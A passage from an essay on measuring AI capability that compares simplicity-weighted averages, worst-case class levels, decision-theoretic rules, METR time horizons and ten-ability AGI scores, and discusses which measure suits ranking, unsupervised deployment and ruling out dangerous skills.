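As Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say, speed matters less the longer the test runs. But the time limit grows exponentially, so the test would have to run for more than 10⁵⁰ seconds before those 35 zeros made up only a tenth of all results. A tester can start with a longer limit, but must then know something about the agent in advance, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's other version avoids the problem by counting actions instead of seconds, but it therefore ignores speed.

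### People against Q-learning

In a test from the same line of research, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues found that people did no better than a simple tabular Q-learning algorithm. Legg and Veness describe the test's environments as networks of 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states, in which the rewarding and punishing states change along a fixed random path.

The result is better evidence about the test than about whether people are more capable in general than a table of numbers. Legg and Veness suspect that environments with simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. A computer stores a small table for nine states exactly, while a person has to keep track of arbitrary connections and can't use much of what they know about objects, language or other people.

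A larger sample of the same environments would estimate the average more precisely, but it would still be an average over tasks that leave out most of what people do better than Q-learning. The result shows that a test can follow the general plan of Υ and still fail to rank two agents whose general abilities are obviously very different. It doesn't show that people would have a low Υ, because the test is far from a sample of all computable environments, as Legg and Veness point out.

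### Counting the evaders

A class level requires a result for every environment in the class. In Hibbard's finite-state version of the prediction game, an evader with m states is a table with 2m entries, one for each combination of its state and the predictor's last bit. Each entry gives one of m next states and one of two bits, so there are 2m ways to fill it. The number of evaders is therefore

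(2m)^(2m).

| States, m | Evaders | Time at a million games per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | less than a second |
| 2 | 256 | less than a second |
| 3 | 46,656 | less than a second |
| 4 | 16,777,216 | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 10,000,000,000 | about 3 hours |
| 10 | about 10²⁶ | about 3 trillion years |

Many of these tables describe the same behaviour, because renumbering the states doesn't change it. For 10 states, skipping these duplicates shortens the work by a factor of at most 362,880, which still leaves about nine million years. Class 1,024 has more than 10^6,700 tables. Nobody will ever test an agent on all of them, although a proof can show that a particular program, such as the elimination predictor, passes.

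The alternative is to test a sample. Suppose that a game of fixed length settles whether an agent passes. One failure in the sample then refutes the claim that the agent passes the whole class, but a sample without failures doesn't prove it. If an agent fails against a share p of the evaders, its chance of passing N games against randomly chosen evaders is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1% and N = 300, this is about 4.9%. So passing all 300 games gives 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below about 1%.

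With four states, 1% of the class is still more than 167,000 evaders. If only one evader in the class is bad, a tester would have to try 95% of them, or nearly 16 million, to be 95% sure of finding it. With the same 300 games, the tester could estimate the agent's average success rate to within about 6 percentage points, whatever the size of the class.

Choosing tables at random also produces simple evaders more often than complex ones. An evader with four states plays 1 forever if both entries for its starting state lead back to that state and produce a 1. One table in 64 has this property, so 300 random games would almost certainly expose an agent that can't predict "always 1". But only six of the almost 17 million possible tables produce any particular evader whose behaviour depends on every entry. An agent that failed only against that evader would almost certainly pass all 300 games.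 A tester who cares about such failures should look for them deliberately, for example by studying how the agent works.

### Waiting for "eventually"

Hibbard's actual standard is harder to test than a game of fixed length, because an agent passes if it eventually stops making errors. No finite run of predictions can show whether an unknown agent passes, even in a single environment. An agent that has made a million correct predictions might be programmed to start guessing after that, and one that has made a million errors might be about to learn the pattern.

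A known limit on the agent's memory changes this. If an agent without randomness has k states and the evader has m, there are at most 4km combinations of their states and last bits. Once a combination recurs, the game repeats forever. A tester can therefore run the game for 8km rounds and check the second half for errors. If there are any, the agent will keep making errors forever; otherwise it will never make another.

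For an agent with 20 bits of memory and an evader with four states, this takes about 34 million rounds, which a computer can easily run. With 100 bits of memory, it takes about 4 × 10³¹ rounds, or more than a quadrillion years at a billion rounds per second. Any modern computer has far more than 100 bits of memory, so a tester has to set a deadline for learning, and an agent fails even if it would have learned the pattern one round after the deadline.

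Averages don't have this problem if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after round 100 make up only 0.6% of the possible total, so a tester can stop there and know the largest possible error. Legg and Veness considered discounting for AIQ but preferred undiscounted trials of fixed length, because discounting gives the least weight to the last rounds, when an agent has learned the most.

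## Which measure suits which judgement about AI systems

Choosing between an average and a requirement of success everywhere is an old problem in decision theory, which studies how to choose when the result depends on facts nobody knows yet. Suppose a company has to pick one of three AI agents for a job that may turn out to be routine or unusual. The table gives each agent's value in each case.

| Agent | Routine | Unusual | Average if routine has a 90% chance | Worst result | Greatest regret |
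|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), discusses three rules, and each agent is the best choice under one of them. Let w(c, s) be the value of choice c in state s of the world, and π(s) the probability of that state.

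- The Bayesian rule picks the c with the highest Σ π(s) × w(c, s). Here it picks X.
- Maximin picks the c whose lowest w(c, s) is highest, which is Z.
- Minimax regret looks at how far w(c, s) falls short of the best available choice in each state, and picks the c whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is Y.

Υ, the simplicity-weighted average, follows the Bayesian rule with the universal prior as π. A class level is closer to maximin, which uses the worst result in a given set of environments. The class level is how far that set can grow before the worst result drops below a given pass mark.

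### The dispute over Occam's razor

Dominitz and Manski welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject weighting those environments by simplicity. They find "simplicity" vague and point out that people disagree about what it means. Whatever the definition, they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning researchers defend Occam's razor on the practical ground that it helps a program learn from limited data, which doesn't require the truth to be simple. Simple and complex things also exist side by side in nature, where particles combine into galaxies and individuals into nations.

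The complaint about vagueness is weaker than the one about likelihood, because Kolmogorov complexity has an exact definition once someone fixes a reference machine. Legg and Hutter can reply to the complaint about likelihood that their weights are meant to reward good guessing, but a user who wants to know how well a system will do in practice needs weights that match how likely the system is to meet each environment.

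Dominitz and Manski think intelligence consists in drawing up a realistic list of possible states, without making unsupported assumptions or ignoring what is known. They don't propose another formula for intelligence. They find minimax regret appealing, but they accept that decision theory doesn't show any of the three rules to be more intelligent than the others.

Dominitz and Manski's main illustration is an election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. With no assumption about the people who didn't answer, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. If they had the same views as those who answered, it was 54.4%. An intermediate assumption, such as that the two groups differed by at most five points, would give a range of about 49% to 59%. Dominitz and Manski favour assumptions of this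 kind, provided there is evidence for the limit.

A Bayesian would reply that worst-case rules let very unlikely cases determine the choice. If the chance of unusual work were one in a million, maximin would still pick Z, and the company would almost certainly lose 0.4 without any benefit. The statistician Leonard Savage similarly criticized maximin's pessimism in 1951. Minimax regret is less extreme, but it would still pick Y over X.

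Worst-case rules also require a crude judgement of probability. They give full influence to every state on the list and ignore all others, so somebody has to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to include.

The reply is convincing when people have a fair idea of the probabilities, but less so when they don't. In the table, X has the highest average if the chance of routine work is above two thirds, Y if it is between one half and two thirds, and Z if it is below one half. A company that knows only that routine work is "fairly likely" can't use the average to choose, but it can still find out which agent never does badly.

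### A task length for each success rate

The best-known measure of progress in current AI fixes a success rate and reports a length of task. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls this length the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

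log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log t,

where p is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p equals 0.8. This is a success curve with human working time as the measure of difficulty.

For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon about 3 hours. METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people 8 hours or longer.

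If the horizons were exactly 16 and 3 hours, extrapolating the same curve would give a success rate of 91% on one-hour tasks, and the rate would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Neither horizon implies the same success rate on every task of that length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts therefore could not raise the share of tasks it completed at least once far above two thirds. If it had instead had an even chance on every task, three attempts would have produced at least one success on 87.5% of them.

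A time horizon measured on one kind of work is also weak evidence about other kinds, because METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR times people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked models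 to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent may find one eight-hour task much harder than another, and a single measure of difficulty can't capture that difference. The general scales published in *Nature* in 2026 instead rate how much each task demands of several abilities. An evaluator can then compare those demands with a system's strengths to predict whether it will succeed on a task it hasn't tried.

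### Ten abilities in one number

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
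| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are no guide to the newest systems. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

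The total is an average, so a strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. A system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next would still earn nine points for scoring 90% on speed, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system is generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

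Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but combines them differently. If the scores are s₁, …, s_n, their generalised mean is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's overall measure is the average of M_p over all p from −1 to 1.

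For example, compare a system that has nine abilities at 0.9 and one at 0 with another that has all ten at 0.5.

| Rule | Nine at 0.9, one at 0 | Ten at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

The uneven system scores much higher on the ordinary average but lower on Fourati's measure. A single score of zero makes M_p zero for every p at or below 0, which is half the range, so a system with a zero can't score more than half its ordinary average on Fourati's measure.

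Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth to keep the formula from collapsing. GPT-5, whose earlier total was 58%, then has a geometric mean of 16% and an overall score of 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. With a trillionth instead of a millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 4%, and with a true zero it would be 0%. No measurement of GPT-5's memory is precise enough to distinguish between these values, so the 16% mostly results from the choice of constant.

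Fourati argues that the lower scores are more realistic because they are close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where the Pro version got about 18%. But a test's designers can raise or lower scores by choosing easier or harder questions, so the agreement is weak evidence.

A bigger problem is that scores under strict rules depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 gets 70% for reasoning because it does well on deduction and planning but scores zero on adapting to unstated rules. If Fourati combines these subskills with a weighted geometric mean instead of an average, the 70% becomes 19%. Seven of the ten abilities include a subskill on which GPT-5 scored zero, so taking the minimum of the subskills would give it zero for all seven. The ordinary average doesn't have this problem, as long as the subskills' weights add up to the weight of the ability.

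### Ranking systems and tracking progress

An average is the right kind of score for ranking systems or tracking their progress, because almost any improvement raises it. A class level can stay the same for years while a system gets much better, if the system still fails one simple task, such as the C-test puzzle about tastes.

The choice of weights matters less for comparing two systems than the argument about Occam's razor suggests. If one system does at least as well as the other at every level of difficulty, it ranks at least as high under any weights. If each does better at some levels, someone has to decide which levels matter more.

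Replacing hours with a better measure of task difficulty changes how quickly AI systems seem to be improving, though it needn't change which of two systems is ahead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

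According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical error, but it can't show that ten points at the top of the index represent as much progress as ten points lower down.

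Averages also become unreliable when a system solves nearly everything in the test. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. Around the same time, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Anyone comparing two leading models should check whether their intervals overlap before comparing the estimates.

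### Trusting a system with unsupervised work

A manager who plans to leave an agent alone needs to know how likely it is to finish a whole series of tasks without failing. Suppose it must do twenty tasks in a row, any failure ruins the result, and failures are independent. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each task completes all twenty about 1% of the time, while one with a 99% chance does so about 82% of the time. An agent with a long 50% horizon may therefore be useless for this job.

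Failures usually aren't independent, though, which can help. If GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of the two-hour tasks and someone can tell in advance which ones, the manager can give it those. The useful claim is that the agent passes every task in a stated class at a high rate. That claim is a class level with Hibbard's softer pass mark, except that the class contains the tasks the agent will meet instead of everything up to some complexity. Lu and colleagues' certificates work this way, covering some parts of a maze and leaving out others.

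The class of environments has to be realistic in Dominitz and Manski's sense. No agent would succeed in every computable environment, while a class of only benchmark tasks would leave out much of what goes wrong at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and very few tasks punish a single mistake. The last difference matters most for unsupervised work, because an agent that recovers from ten errors in a benchmark might make an irreversible one at work.

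There is some evidence that the difference is large. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark. He adds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These figures cover research work at two companies, so they may not apply to simpler jobs. They are still a good reason not to read METR's 80% horizon as the length of job that an agent can do alone.

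An average is enough when mistakes do little harm and somebody notices them, because the manager can correct them and mainly needs to know how often they will happen. When mistakes do serious harm, it may be easier to shrink the class of environments where the agent must succeed than to improve the agent. For example, an agent that can draft payments but can't send them has fewer ways to cause harm, so it has to succeed in fewer situations.

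### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Neither measure can show that a system lacks a dangerous skill. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before or after general intelligence, including one that can engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such a system could be very bad at most other things, so it could have a low average and a class level of 0, like the specialist in the earlier toy case.

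The danger is that the system succeeds at least once. To rule this out, a tester has to show that the system fails whatever anyone asks it and whatever tools they give it. This is a claim about every attempt, just as a class level is a claim about every environment, except that it requires failure instead of success. A test that stops at the first failure, or averages over many tasks, isn't designed to find a single success.

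Repeated failure is weaker evidence that a system can't do a dangerous task than it seems. As with the 300 games against random evaders, 300 failed attempts show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. If the rate is 1%, someone who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failures. Even that limit would apply to a determined attacker only if the tester's attempts resembled the attacker's, and the attacker may have better prompts or more patience.

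A more promising approach is to look for a step the system can't do. The chance of completing a chain of steps is never higher than the chance of completing its hardest step. If a weapon requires ten steps and the system never manages the seventh, it can't complete the weapon, however well it does the other nine. This is the only part of the argument where the minimum is clearly the right way to combine results.

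But the seventh step must have no substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how current systems get around their weaknesses, for instance by holding a whole codebase in working memory because they can't store it permanently, or by searching the internet for facts they would otherwise get wrong. A person could also do the missing step. So a tester who relies on a bottleneck has to test the system together with the people and tools it might work with.

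### Calling a system generally intelligent

People disagree most about the fourth judgement because "general" can mean either broad or without gaps.

The best argument for an average comes from how we judge people. A blind person would score close to zero on visual processing, and a patient with severe amnesia would score close to zero on memory storage. If we measured general intelligence by the minimum score, both would have almost none, which is absurd. A geometric mean penalises a low score less, since 1% on one ability and 100% on the other nine give 63%, but it is still zero if any score is exactly zero. Most people judge intelligence by what someone can do across a wide range of situations, and allow for some things the person can't do at all. Legg and Hutter's informal definition and the scale in *From AGI to ASI* work the same way.

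Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a related case without appealing to intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution, an average with explicit weights. An evaluator can use this score without finding a hidden quality called intelligence or settling on a fixed list of important tasks, and can change the distribution if users start to need other tasks.

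Dhar and colleagues also note that systems with the same mean can fail on very different tasks, as agents A and D did in the example with thirty environments. They therefore want evaluators to look at the shape of the success curve as well, and they adopt Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality.

The best case for requiring success everywhere is that someone who calls a system generally intelligent is promising that it can handle tasks nobody has tried yet. An employer assumes that a generally competent new employee will remember tomorrow what they learn today. An assistant that scores 0.9 on everything else but can't do this will disappoint the employer in almost every job that lasts longer than a day. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose performance is limited by its weakest part.

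The example of the blind person answers this well if people can often work around the missing ability, but less well if nearly every task needs it. A rule that treats all ten abilities alike, whether an average or a minimum, can't distinguish these cases. A better rule would set a minimum for the few abilities that other abilities depend on and average the rest, but someone would have to identify those few by experiment.

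Hendrycks and colleagues average a system's scores across abilities, but they call it an AGI only if the average is 100%, which requires a score of 100% on every ability. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all equal at that point. Under their definition, the choice between averages and Fourati's measure therefore affects how close a system seems to be to AGI, but not whether it counts as one.

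So it matters who decides what "everywhere" includes, and when. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives Hendrycks and colleagues credit for taking their ten abilities from an existing theory of human psychology. A developer that discovers its system has no memory can't then drop memory from the list without openly revising the definition. Fixing the class of environments in advance offers the same protection. An average offers less if the tester can still adjust the weights after seeing the results.

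METR's latest results show why the label "general" is still in dispute. A model that codes well but can't design one useful evaluation may have a high average over a suite of mostly coding tasks. Someone who means "broad" by "general" could reasonably call this model general within software, but someone who means "without gaps" couldn't, even if it did well on more coding tasks.

### What benchmarks lack

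None of these tests is a version of Υ or of a class level, although their scores look similar. People chose the tasks for practical reasons. METR needed tasks that a program could score, so for a long time its suite contained few that depended on judgement.

A benchmark also has no prior over environments. Its designers choose its weights, for example by giving each ability 10%, and every task outside the benchmark has a weight of zero. What a high Υ guarantees about a particular environment depends on that environment's weight, so a high benchmark score guarantees nothing about new tasks.

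Passing every task in a benchmark doesn't establish a class level, because a class contains every environment up to its limit. If a system passed all 31 of METR's tasks that take 8 hours or longer, we could be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 9% of such tasks, provided the 31 were a random sample of them. But nobody has a list of all such tasks to sample from.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining abilities with task descriptions instead of a fixed set of questions. An evaluator can write new questions, which makes it harder for a company to raise its system's score by training on the test. However, two evaluators may disagree about which questions belong, and therefore about whether a system has passed.

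If a designer published an exact rule for generating tasks, the weight of each task could be known and the class of tasks could have clear limits. Legg and Veness's AIQ has such a rule, and anyone can use it to sample as many new environments as they like. But those environments are random programs in a nine-symbol language, and a company that wants an agent to handle its accounts would learn more by testing it on a hundred of its own invoices.
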